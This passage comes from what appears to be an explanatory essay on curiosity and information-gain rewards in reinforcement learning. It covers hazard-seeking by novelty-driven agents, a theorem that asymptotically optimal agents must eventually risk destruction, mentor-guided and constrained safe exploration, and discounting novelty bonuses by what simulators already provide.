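| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of squared changes in square roots | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two, which Orseau and colleagues had also proposed, reward the incomplete sequence more because the agent earns more by changing its beliefs in several small steps than all at once. Revealing everything at once raises one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the others to zero, for a total absolute change of 1.88. Revealing one bit halves the number of possible worlds and changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so three such steps earn the agent 3.

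Information gain avoids this problem because its expected total depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the beginning and the end. A reward for absolute changes in belief, by contrast, could make a robot run three small trials instead of one that would reduce its uncertainty more, and every trial wears the robot down.

### Finite and infinite sets of worlds

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain is reliable when the agent considers a finite number of worlds and gives each a positive probability. Without discounting, a policy that strictly dominates another always has a higher total information gain. If some policy can reproduce the evidence from every other policy, the policies with the highest total information gain are exactly those that can reproduce it. The same guarantee holds for the sum of squared changes.

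The proof depends on the probability of the least likely world. If every world has a probability of at least a, a conversion with an average error of ε has an error of at most ε/a in any one world. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.1 percent means an error of at most 1.6 percent in any one of them.

With infinitely many worlds, the probabilities can get arbitrarily close to zero and this limit disappears. In the alarm example, an agent that skips inspection and hears nothing in thirty checks gives a later ring a probability of about one in a billion. Its average uncertainty is almost zero, but it still can't tell from its record whether the alarm will ring very late or never. Over unlimited time without discounting, every policy gains 2 bits in total, so the reward no longer favors inspection.

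Any discount or finite deadline prevents this failure by restoring the preference for inspection. An owner who trusts the one-in-a-billion estimate would also lose almost nothing by ignoring a late alarm, unless the alarm signaled an enormous loss. The problem is serious when the probabilities of rare failures are guesses. Viteri and colleagues construct another score that ranks policies correctly for any set of worlds, but prove that no general algorithm can compute it.

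### A planning study with 22 sets of worlds

A robot on a real plant may be able to run only a few trials, so Viteri and colleagues also examined short experiments. They calculated policies for 22 sets of four or eight worlds. Seven sets had a deliberate structure, such as a choice between two noisy sensors, and the other 15 were random. Besides existing rewards, they tested two objectives that directly minimize the conversion error. One minimizes the average error over 128 three-step experiments, and the other minimizes the error for the hardest of those experiments.

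The policies first collected three observations and were then tested on the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments. Minimizing the average error did better than rewarding squared changes in belief in 18 sets, tied in two, and did worse in two. But in a further comparison, policies that minimized the worst error while keeping at least as much of the squared-change reward beat the average-error policies in 15 sets and lost in six.

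Another test used six fixed three-step experiments as references, one from each method. For each method, the table shows the number of sets, out of 22, in which its record could reproduce all six experiments with an error of at most 0.02.

| Method | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Squared changes in belief | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
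| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average conversion error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Worst conversion error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Information gain did better than counts or random actions, but with five steps it still failed in 14 sets. The two new objectives had an advantage in this test because they target three-step experiments, like the reference experiments. In an earlier benchmark with ten sets, a related objective never beat the squared-change reward and lost to it five times.

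Viteri and colleagues do not conclude that any one objective is best. They designed the analyses after looking at the cases, gave the planner the exact probabilities for each world, and optimized each objective directly. No agent had to learn from samples, so the study can't show how well a neural network trained with a reward like VIME's would explore.

### What perfect information gain still leaves out

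Even an agent that computes information gain exactly can collect the wrong information. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other permanently unavailable. Neither choice dominates the other, and if each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, either choice gains one bit of information. If one bit tells the robot whether a seal leaks and the other tells it which supplier painted the pump, information gain gives the robot no reason to choose the bit about the seal.

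A perfect measure of information gain reduces the overvaluation if the agent includes its simulator's results in its beliefs. If the earlier robot, with a bonus of 3 units per bit and a simulator that is right 90 percent of the time, also earned the bonus for information gained from simulated results, a later trial could earn less.

| Plan | Net payoff without bonus | Expected bits | Net payoff with bonus |
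|---|---|---|---|
| Run the trial at once | 10.40 | 0.97 | 13.31 |
| Run the simulator and stop | 11.46 | 0.51 | 13.00 |
| Run the simulator, then always the trial | 10.30 | 0.97 | 13.21 |
| Run the simulator, then the trial only after "good" | 11.22 | 0.76 | 13.50 |

The robot now uses the simulator first and skips the trial after a prediction of "bad". After "good", it still runs a trial that isn't worthwhile. Its expected loss is 0.24 units, down from 1.16 with the earlier bonus, which ignored the simulator. If the bonus were below about 0.97 units per bit, the robot would correctly stop after the simulation. As before, information gain itself doesn't determine what the rate should be.

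The measure is also unreliable when the agent's model is wrong. If the robot's model assigns zero probability to a leaking seal, the robot gets no reward for looking for a leak, however useful the inspection would be. A wrong model can also exaggerate how much the robot learns. Suppose the robot estimates a constant temperature from 100 readings and assumes the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, when it is really 0.5. The next reading shifts the robot's beliefs by 0.18 bits on average, about 25 times as much as it would with the correct assumption. The robot could estimate the size of the errors too, but it might still be wrong about something else, such as whether successive errors are independent.

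Viteri and colleagues' criterion gives some support to the earlier reply that general knowledge can help in later tasks. Under Blackwell's ranking, if one record can be used to reproduce another in every possible world, it is at least as useful for any future decision. When two trials cost the same and one ranks above the other, the designers should choose the higher-ranked one.

But many choices don't have a dominant option. In 21 of the 22 pairs of policies in the study's further comparison, neither record could reproduce the other exactly. Choosing between such records requires some idea of which decisions will matter, which counting bits can't provide. Even a dominant trial may not provide enough extra evidence to justify running it. The criterion is clearest when the robot's existing records can already reproduce a trial's result in every world that the designers consider possible. The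 trial then adds nothing to any future decision, so the robot should not run it to learn.

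## Reward for surprise in hazardous states

Novelty and surprise bonuses do not account for the damage a trial can do, and they are often highest in the states where damage is most likely.

### Why dangerous states stay novel

An agent gathers little experience of danger because it learns to avoid states that reduce its reward, and because its visits to them tend to be short, ending when it gets away or breaks something. Suppose the robot has run the plant for 10,000 hours at normal pressure and for 4 hours close to the pressure at which the seal can burst. With a count bonus of β/√n, another hour near the limit earns β/2, fifty times the β/100 it earns at normal pressure.

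Penalizing damage doesn't remove this attraction immediately. Suppose β is 10 units and each hour near the limit carries an average penalty of 2 units, 1 for wear and 1 for a 1 percent chance of an accident that loses 100 units. A robot that accounts for both will keep going back until the bonus falls to 2. That takes about 21 more hours, with a 19 percent chance of at least one accident. If the robot accounts only for wear, it will spend about 96 more hours there, and the chance rises to 62 percent. Once the robot stays away, the bonus stops shrinking because the count no longer grows, so a slightly lower estimate of the risk is enough to send it back.

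On average, surprise bonuses favor hazards with unpredictable outcomes over rare accidents. Once the robot knows that the seal bursts in 1 percent of trials, the average surprise is only 0.08 bits per trial. An obstacle that stops the robot half the time gives a full bit per attempt for as long as the odds stay even. But when the seal does burst, the surprise is 6.6 bits, which gives a bonus of 20 units at the earlier rate of 3 units per bit. If the designers forgot to include the 100-unit loss in the task reward, a burst would be the most rewarding result of a trial.

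### An agent that plays around a moving skull

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Its behavior in Pitfall! was similar.

They suggest this might happen because dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent has experienced few of them compared with safer states. Their record of the bonus during one successful game fits this explanation. Eight of the peaks they labeled came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, four when it lost a life and three when it passed a difficult obstacle.

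Burda and colleagues don't report how often the agent did this, and they didn't test the tentative explanation for it. The skull, the lasers and the bridges all move or change, so they may keep producing unfamiliar images whether or not they are dangerous. One test would be to make the skull harmless and see whether the agent still jumps over it.

### What "game over" costs

A design choice may also have made the danger more attractive. Agents in games usually learn from *episodic* returns, which count reward only until "game over". Burda and colleagues ended the task reward there but let the intrinsic reward continue into the next game.

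"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" gives the example of a player called Alice, who is attempting a tricky maneuver to reach a suspected secret room. She will probably lose the game, but then she would only have to replay the familiar opening. Suppose Alice expects 100 units of novelty if she plays on safely. The secret room would add 50, she has a 20 percent chance of reaching it, and replaying the opening would lose her 10. If novelty after a "game over" doesn't count, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 150 = 30, which is less than 100, so she should not try. If it does count, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 90 = 102, so she should.

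This is reasonable in a game that can restart, and it worked. Agents trained only on the bonus found more rooms with the continuing return, and one run reached 21 of the 24. When Burda and colleagues added the task reward, the continuing return still led to more rooms, though the average score was about the same. They kept the task reward episodic because an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever. The agent therefore estimates the two returns separately and adds them:

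V = V_E + V_I

where V_E is the expected task reward until "game over" and V_I is the expected intrinsic reward, including what later games will bring.

This may help explain why the agent began playing with the skull when it did. Once the agent has collected every reward it knows how to get, V_E is close to zero whether it lives or dies, and V_I continues after death, so neither term gives it much reason to stay alive.

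A real plant doesn't restart by itself. If a failed trial ended the robot's work for good, a trial with Alice's numbers would be worth 30, but a robot that used the continuing return would still value it at 102. If a crew can repair the plant, the robot goes on learning, but the owner pays for the repair and the lost production. The continuing return includes neither cost, so designers who use it on real equipment must include both in the task reward.

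### Agents that must try everything

The skull observation concerns one algorithm in two games. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem about a much wider class of idealized agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They start from *ergodicity*, a common assumption in reinforcement learning that an agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 under a suitable policy. If this holds, every mistake is reversible. The assumption fails when a burst seal can ruin the plant.

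Cohen and colleagues drop it and consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with no restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V^π(h) be the expected discounted reward from following policy π after history h, also scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

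V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows longer. This is a lenient standard, because it compares the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal.

The theorem also requires the *No Heaven* assumption, that no sequence of actions in the real environment leads to almost perfect rewards forever. Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability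 to act before it could no longer harm itself.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which the agent could carry out some plan, such as opening the valve fully for an hour, but the agent only ever does so 49 times.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that the fiftieth attempt brings perfect rewards forever. A computer could simulate this world, so the agent must also do well there.
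3. The agent never makes the fiftieth attempt, so the two worlds look the same to it and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1 while receiving clearly less, because the real world has no heaven. The gap between V* and V^π therefore doesn't shrink to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal.
5. The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing the event, the chance that it hasn't happened after N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which shrinks to zero.

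With ε at 1 percent, the chance of avoiding the event is at most 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for *weakly* asymptotically optimal agents, for which only the average gap has to shrink to zero. The result covers BayesExp and a similar agent called Inq, whose probability of exploring depends on the expected information gain. It also covers posterior sampling, which uses no bonus. The danger therefore comes from requiring an agent to do well in every possible world, which it can achieve with or without a curiosity reward.

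### Agents with weaker aims

An agent that doesn't aim for asymptotic optimality can stop exploring. The idealized planner AIXI, for example, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

Cohen and colleagues give a small example with two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50 percent chance that this time never comes. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step counts for 90 percent of the one before. At the start, the chance that the second action already works is 25 percent. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, more than the first action's 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the chance that it will ever work falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stay with the first action permanently.

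By the same reasoning, the theorem doesn't apply to a robot whose count bonus shrinks to zero. Such a robot may give up on a dangerous setting after a few dozen trials, but it could still have an accident during those trials, as the earlier figures showed. The theorem also doesn't specify when an accident would happen, so an agent could meet the standard and still run safely for longer than any plant will last.

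Inaccessibility can also be useful. If a mechanical stop keeps the valve from opening beyond 80 percent, and the seal can burst only above that, then a burst is inaccessible from the first day, and the robot can try every available setting any number of times. Designers can block known hazards this way, as long as the stop doesn't also block the good settings.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

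Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that doesn't explore on its own. At each step, it either takes the action it currently believes is best or lets a mentor choose. The mentor could be a person or a program that the designers trust, and doesn't have to be an expert at the task. The probability of deferring to the mentor is

p = Σ_m Σ_k [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] × min{ 1, (η/m) × G(m, k) }

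where m runs over every possible length of exploration and k runs from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. The constant η sets how readily the agent defers. The weights in the square brackets add up to 1, so p can't exceed 1. Including the estimates from recent steps keeps p high for long enough that the mentor has a chance to complete a sequence of m actions.

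Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose set of possible mentors includes the real one and whose discounting limits how far ahead it looks. They prove that the probability that the agent defers to its mentor goes to zero, because it has only a finite amount to learn, and that its value comes to match or exceed the mentor's.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells at least five moves from the start contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell also had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than posterior sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor in only 6.7 percent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

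This supports the idea but is an easy case, since the mentor knew every trap. On a real plant, the engineer may not know that a seal leaks above 60 percent. Cohen and colleagues also note that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it may still generalize badly and destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs. Mentee's information gain includes what it learns about the mentor's habits, so Mentee may take up the engineer's time for knowledge that won't improve any decision.

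A later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, gives a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting. Its agent can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns in one state to similar states. The paper proves that the agent's regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are permanent. The average loss per step and the share of steps with a question therefore both fall toward zero.

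### Whether a curious agent would protect itself

A defender of curiosity rewards could reply that an agent that wants information will protect itself, because it learns nothing once destroyed. Suppose the robot expects to learn one bit an hour while it works. A risky trial offers 5 extra bits but has a 10 percent chance of destroying the robot. If the robot discounts later information by 1 percent an hour, its future learning is worth 99 bits. The risk reduces its expected future learning by 9.9 bits, more than the trial offers, so it declines. The argument holds if the robot looks far enough ahead, the harm is to the robot itself, and its model predicts that harm.

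With a discount of 10 percent an hour, the same future is worth only 9 bits. The risk then lowers the expected reward by 0.9 bits, and the robot runs the trial. Designers may have good reasons for a short horizon. Burda and colleagues discounted intrinsic rewards by 1 percent per step, so a discovery 500 steps ahead counted for less than 1 percent of its value. When they lengthened the horizon for the intrinsic reward as well as the task reward, performance got worse.

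An agent's incentive to protect itself can also disappear as it learns. Suppose only 20 bits remain for the robot to learn safely, and the risky trial yields its 5 bits whatever happens. Without discounting, running the trial first gives 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 bits on average, while running it last gives 25. The robot will therefore put the trial off until it has learned everything else, when being destroyed would no longer cause it to miss any reward. If the trial is available only today, the robot will run it immediately, because 23 bits is more than the 20 it would get by skipping it.

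The argument fails completely when the harm falls on something other than the learner. If the robot's software runs on a server in another building, a burst seal can flood the plant or injure a worker without erasing any of the software's memory. The accident may even provide rare and informative readings. A backup copy of the software would have a similar effect, since losing one machine would barely interrupt the learning.

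Agents may also fail to avoid harm they can predict. In Cohen and colleagues' grid, the agents initially assigned equal probability to a cell being empty or containing a wall, a dispenser or a trap, yet they still fell into traps. When BayesExp and Inq explore, they choose actions only for information, so a reward of −30 doesn't deter them. An agent whose model gives a hazard zero probability has even less reason to avoid it.

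### Students and unmarked pens

People also accept foreseeable harm to satisfy their curiosity. *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) reports four experiments in which people exposed themselves to unpleasant things, including electric shocks, for no apparent benefit. In one, described in Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, the researchers left each of 54 students alone with a pile of pens, some of which gave a shock when clicked. They told 27 students which pens gave shocks and told the rest only that some did. The students who didn't know which pens gave shocks clicked more pens and received more shocks.

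Learning which pens were live had little practical value, since the students could have avoided every shock by leaving the pens alone. Hsee and Ruan conclude that people want to resolve uncertainty for its own sake, even when they expect to dislike the result. They found the same effect in further experiments with the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and photographs of repulsive insects.

The shocks weren't a serious danger, so the experiment doesn't show that curiosity would lead people to risk their lives. In the last experiment, participants were less likely to choose to look at an unpleasant picture if the researchers had encouraged them to predict how they would feel afterward. Adding the expected damage to the robot's calculation would have roughly the same effect.

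### Curiosity within safety limits

A large enough bonus can outweigh any fixed penalty for damage. Many researchers therefore keep damage out of the reward and treat it as a constraint. Each harmful event has a cost, and the agent must

maximize expected reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designers choose. A bigger bonus doesn't raise this limit. But the limit applies to an average. If every collision costs 1 and d is 0.1 per episode, an agent that collides in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint.

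The agent also has to stay within the limit while it learns, and results from the end of training can't show whether it did. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, measures how far an agent exceeds the limit on average over all of training. On a simulated humanoid task, all the methods met the limit at the end, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

*ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) combines a safety constraint with an intrinsic reward for visiting states where the agent's model is uncertain. The agent keeps a set of models that fit its data and considers a policy safe only if it satisfies the constraint under the worst of them. It then picks the safe policy that it expects to lead to the most uncertain states. As the agent gathers data, it can rule out some of the worst models, so more policies count as safe and it can gradually explore further.

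In two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, this agent incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of learning. A version that planned with its average model incurred them, as did an existing curiosity algorithm without a constraint. The safe agent ended with a somewhat lower task reward. On harder tasks with camera images and sparse rewards, it exceeded the safety limit once. But those tests began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations didn't count, because a network with random initial weights can't predict what is safe.

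Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the agent do its dangerous exploring in a learned model of the world. The intrinsic reward again comes from the model's uncertainty. On the real system, a cautious backup policy is always ready to take over, and the agent may take an action only if

cost so far + worst-case cost of taking the action and then handing over to the backup < d

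with later costs discounted. Otherwise, the backup takes control. In the learned model, an imagined run ends at the point where the backup would have stepped in, and the agent is credited with the reward that the backup could be sure of earning from there. This encourages the agent to find safe routes that do better than the backup.

The method stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five tasks where the agent first trained in a simulator that differed from the system it then had to control. It also did so in all five repetitions of an experiment with a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. By the end, the car earned about twice the backup policy's reward. This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent can pursue an intrinsic reward on real hardware without exceeding a safety limit, although hitting a tire with a model car does little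 damage.

Other researchers replace the bonus with a penalty. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an *intrinsic cost*, which steers the agent away from hazards before it reaches them. In one set of simulated movement tasks, the agent never exceeded the cost limit during training. The penalty has to be applied to the right states, since adding a constant 5 to every cost estimate led to more violations than adding 3.

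These guarantees depend on conditions that a plant may not meet. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that earlier work on safe learning without outside help assumed that the agent knows a safe policy from the start, returns to a starting state periodically and can observe the safety costs. The methods of As and colleagues and of Wendl and colleagues also need a safe starting policy, and both learn in episodes. Wendl and colleagues describe learning without resets as an open problem. A plant with years of logs from human operators may well have a safe starting policy, but operators cannot return the plant to its starting state after a seal bursts.

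A constraint also doesn't make the permitted trials useful. In its first phase, the agent designed by As and colleagues seeks out uncertainty anywhere within the safe set, whether or not the knowledge will affect its task. Wendl and colleagues criticize this approach as wasteful and have their agent pursue the task reward and the intrinsic reward together. Their agent can still run a safe trial for information it doesn't need if the intrinsic reward is large enough.

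Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, don't reward surprise at all. Their driving agent uses it to decide when to ask for help. The agent estimates the danger F from the predicted chance of a safety violation and the model's uncertainty, and an expert takes over whenever F exceeds a threshold:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C) × (τ_max − τ_min)

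Here C is the latest prediction error and ρ rescales it relative to recent errors. When the agent's surroundings surprise it more, the threshold falls and the expert takes control sooner. The agent then learns from what the expert did.

Hu and colleagues tested the trained agent in simulated traffic based on real driving records, with other cars altered to behave dangerously. It collided in 13.2 percent of the test scenarios, compared with 43.8 percent for a standard learning algorithm. These figures exclude collisions during training. A small real vehicle trained this way reached its goal in all 80 runs across four obstacle courses, compared with 47 for the standard algorithm.

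Noise can still mislead this agent. A flickering sensor raises the prediction error, and the uncertainty estimate, which averages the spreads that several models predict, also grows with randomness in the world. The agent then calls for help unnecessarily, which usually does less harm than an unnecessary trial. Missed danger is more serious. Hu and colleagues warn that the danger estimate may be wrong when sensors fail or the situation is highly unusual, and the expert may then take over too late.

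## Discounting novelty that a simulator could supply

A robot that stays within its safety limits can still spend days on harmless trials that a simulator could have replaced. Designers can reduce that waste by basing the bonus for a real trial only on what the robot would learn from it beyond the simulator's results.

### The conditional bonus

Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the world, y for the outcome of the real trial and z for the simulator's results. An ordinary information-gain bonus rewards I(θ; y), the expected reduction in uncertainty about θ from seeing y. The discounted bonus rewards

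I(θ; y | z) = H(θ | z) − H(θ | y, z)

where H(θ | z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the agent knows the simulator's results. The information from both sources together is I(θ; z) + I(θ; y | z), so the formula gives the trial credit only for what it adds to the simulator's share.

In the example with two valve settings, the simulator that is right 90 percent of the time reduces the information the trial would add from 0.97 bits to 0.46 on average. The trial would add 0.59 bits after a prediction of "good" and 0.36 after "bad". At 3 units per bit, the bonus falls from 2.91 units to 1.78 or 1.09. Both are below the trial's cost of 2 units, so the bonus alone no longer justifies the trial.

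A robot that plans ahead may still run the trial after a "good" result, because the trial's value of 1.43 units and the bonus of 1.78 add up to about 3.2. The discount doesn't correct an excessive rate per bit.

If the designers apply the discount only after the robot has run the simulator, and give no bonus for simulated results, the robot can keep the full 2.91 units by going straight to the real valve. To prevent this, they have to apply the average discount in advance, whether or not the robot uses the simulator. The table shows the expected payoff of three plans, including the bonus.

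| Plan | Discount only after simulation | Discount in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Run the trial at once | 13.31 | 11.78 |
| Run the simulator and stop | 11.46 | 11.46 |
| Run the simulator, then the trial only after "good" | 11.97 | 11.97 |

The best plan is to stop after the simulation. With the late discount, the robot avoids its own simulator and falls 1.06 units short of that plan. With the advance discount, it runs the simulator first and falls only 0.24 units short.

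A simulated result can also make a real trial more informative. Suppose the robot had thought that B had only a 10 percent chance of being good, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A prediction of "good" from the same simulator would raise the chance to 50 percent, so a real trial would supply a full bit of information. The discount should allow for this, because an unexpected simulated result is a good reason to check the real machine.

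### Adding simulated and recorded experience to the novelty measure

Few agents can calculate I(θ; y | z) exactly. A rough substitute is to give the novelty detector the cheaper evidence before the robot touches the plant:

1. Collect the plant's logs, and run the simulator over the settings it covers.
2. Add these runs to the visit counts. With random network distillation, train the predictor network on them instead.
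3. Use the resulting counts or prediction errors to set the bonus for real trials.
4. Update the detector after every real trial and every new batch of simulations.

*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) supports the second step, noting that a novelty bonus is by design close to zero for states and actions in the detector's training data. The paper uses the bonus as a penalty on unfamiliar actions, to keep an agent close to the recorded data. If designers add the bonus to the reward instead, the robot gains little from repeating what the logs already contain.

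Counting each simulated run as a full visit gives it too much credit if the simulator has errors. Suppose the robot wants to know the average temperature at a valve opening of 70 percent. Each real reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The simulator is off by a fixed, unknown amount, and the designers put its standard deviation at 0.25 degrees. More simulated runs can't average out a fixed error, so if both errors follow bell curves, any number of runs is worth at most (0.5/0.25)² = 4 real readings. With the bonus β/√(n + 0.01), ten thousand simulated runs should therefore lower the bonus from 10β to about β/2, rather than to the β/100 calculated earlier.

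Random network distillation, introduced by Burda and colleagues, uses a predictor that responds to how an observation looks. If designers train it on clean simulated images, it may give real images a high bonus only because they contain glare and dust. The discount would work only if the simulated and real inputs looked alike.

Recorded data from the same plant have no simulator error. McInroe, Jelley and colleagues (2023), in *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, come close to an explicit discount for such data. They study agents that learn from a fixed record and then get a limited number of steps in the environment. New data, they argue, should not duplicate the record, since duplicates waste interactions, and should come from parts of the environment where rewards are relatively high. Their method, PTGOOD, works as follows:

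1. Train a model on the record that estimates how likely each combination of state and action is to appear there.
2. When choosing the next action, take candidates from the current policy and add a little random variation.
3. Use a learned model of the environment to imagine where the candidates lead over several steps.
4. Choose actions that lead to combinations the record is unlikely to contain.

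PTGOOD leaves the task reward unchanged. McInroe and colleagues first tried adding a random network distillation bonus to the reward when the agent began to act, with weights from 0 to 50. In two simulated movement tasks, large weights made performance collapse at the start because the altered reward destroyed what the agent had learned from the recorded data. PTGOOD often found the best policy within 10,000 steps in a simulated walking task and within 50,000 in a harder humanoid task, even when the recorded data came from random actions.

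### Planning towards novelty inside a learned model

A curiosity bonus based on prediction error has an inefficiency of its own: the agent can compute it only after visiting a state, when some of the novelty has gone. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, designed an agent called Plan2Explore that looks for novelty in advance. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what would follow from its actions, and practices exploring inside that model:

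1. Collect a few episodes of random behavior as a dataset D.
2. Train the world model on D.
3. Train several smaller networks on D, each predicting one step ahead.
4. Train an exploration policy on imagined runs of the world model. The reward is the disagreement among the small networks.
5. Follow that policy in the environment, add the results to D, and return to step 2.

With K networks and predictions μ₁ to μ_K, the disagreement is their variance:

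b = [1/(K − 1)] Σ_k ‖μ_k − average μ‖²

Sekar and colleagues used five networks and derived this bonus as an approximation of information gain. It is a version of the ensemble bonus described earlier, which shrinks as the networks learn from more data.

The agent explored for 1,000 episodes without a task reward. Designers then gave it a task and another 100 to 150 episodes, after which it was competitive with an agent that had received the task reward throughout. In tests with a simulated running animal, the exploring agent's model supported running forward, running backward and flipping in both directions, while an agent trained only to run forward failed at the other three. This is an advantage when designers don't know the robot's future tasks, but the exploration took a million steps, which would take 114 years on a plant where each step takes an hour.

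Plan2Explore helps an agent choose better real trials, but its imagined runs can't replace any of those trials as evidence. The world model learns only from D, so running it adds no information about the world beyond what D already contains. An engineer's simulator is different because it can include physics that the robot has never observed. Sekar and colleagues do not propose it, but designers could turn Plan2Explore into a discount by adding simulator runs and plant logs to D before steps 2 and 3. The small networks' predictions would then differ less for settings that the simulator had covered, so trying those settings on the real valve would earn less reward.

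Later systems use world models in similar ways. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses one to guide a robot towards experiences that improve its vision. *ExploreVLA* (2026) scores possible driving paths by how uncertain a world model is about them. In 1,000 scenes of driving straight ahead, changing the speed moved the path 5.82 meters from the recorded one but earned a bonus of only 0.04. Changing the direction moved it 2.15 meters and earned 0.29. When the model can predict what happens at a different speed, trying that speed therefore earns little reward, even if it moves the path far from the recorded one.

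*Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) doesn't use the extra networks. Its agent imagines several action sequences from the same state and compares their predicted total rewards. It also imagines its usual sequence repeatedly to measure how much the reward varies when the behavior stays the same. The exploration signal is the spread across the alternatives relative to that variation. This should reduce the reward for useless knowledge, since alternatives with the same predicted reward produce little spread.

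Disagreement can also be low where the model is wrong. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes earlier findings that, in world models of the type Plan2Explore uses, long imagined runs tend to drift towards situations that are well represented in the data. The networks therefore agree while the run moves further from what would really happen. A robot relying on disagreement could then skip a real trial it needs.

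### Moving up a chain of simulators

Engineers often have several simulators, from a quick sketch to a detailed physical model. *Multi-fidelity reinforcement learning* arranges them in order of accuracy, with the real machine last. The agent starts with the least accurate and moves up when it has little left to learn there. Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar (2017), in *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, extended an earlier algorithm of this type so that what the agent learns in one state also informs its estimates for similar states:

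1. Begin in the least accurate simulator.
2. Choose an action, usually the one with the highest estimated value.
3. Before taking it at a higher level, check how uncertain the agent is about that action according to what it has learned below. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, go down one level and practice there.
4. Otherwise take the action, record the result and update the estimates.
5. If the total uncertainty over the last few actions falls below a second threshold, move up one level.
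6. Repeat until the estimates stop changing by much.

The agent can also go back to the simulator after a surprise on the real machine. Suryan and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot that had to drive along a corridor without crashing. The robot measured distances in seven directions with a laser and could choose among 19 turning rates. Its reward was the sum of these distances, up to 35, or −50 for a collision. Whenever the robot went back to the simulator, the program rearranged the simulated obstacles to match its latest laser readings.

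The robot approached the maximum reward with fewer real samples than with any of three alternatives. One alternative learned only in the corridor. The other two first took 100 samples in the simulator, after which one stopped learning and the other continued on the real robot. The comparison averaged only two trials, so it is weak evidence about how much the method reduces real sampling.

Suryan and colleagues ran a separate test with two simulators, a simple grid and a detailed model of a flying robot. As they added noise to the grid, the agent needed more samples from the detailed model, which takes more resources to run, and those samples made up a larger share of the total. The noisier grid therefore saved fewer detailed-model samples, as the conditional formula would predict.

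A chain controls the order in which an agent uses its sources, but not the reward for a real trial. If the valve robot's bonus didn't account for the simulator, the chain would still make the robot use the simulator first. But the robot could earn the full bonus once it moved to the real valve, so it would need the discounted bonus as well.

In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) do let the agent's knowledge affect its reward. Their learner uses an inaccurate and an accurate simulator to look for ways to make another system fail. Once the learner knows every step of a route to failure, the algorithm lowers the reward for the most decisive step so that the learner looks for other failures. In a 4 × 4 grid where only the accurate simulator modeled puddles correctly, using both simulators found up to six times as many failures per sample early on, but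 the advantage disappeared as learning finished. Lowering the reward strongly enough increased the number of failures found by up to 15 percent.

### Information per unit of cost

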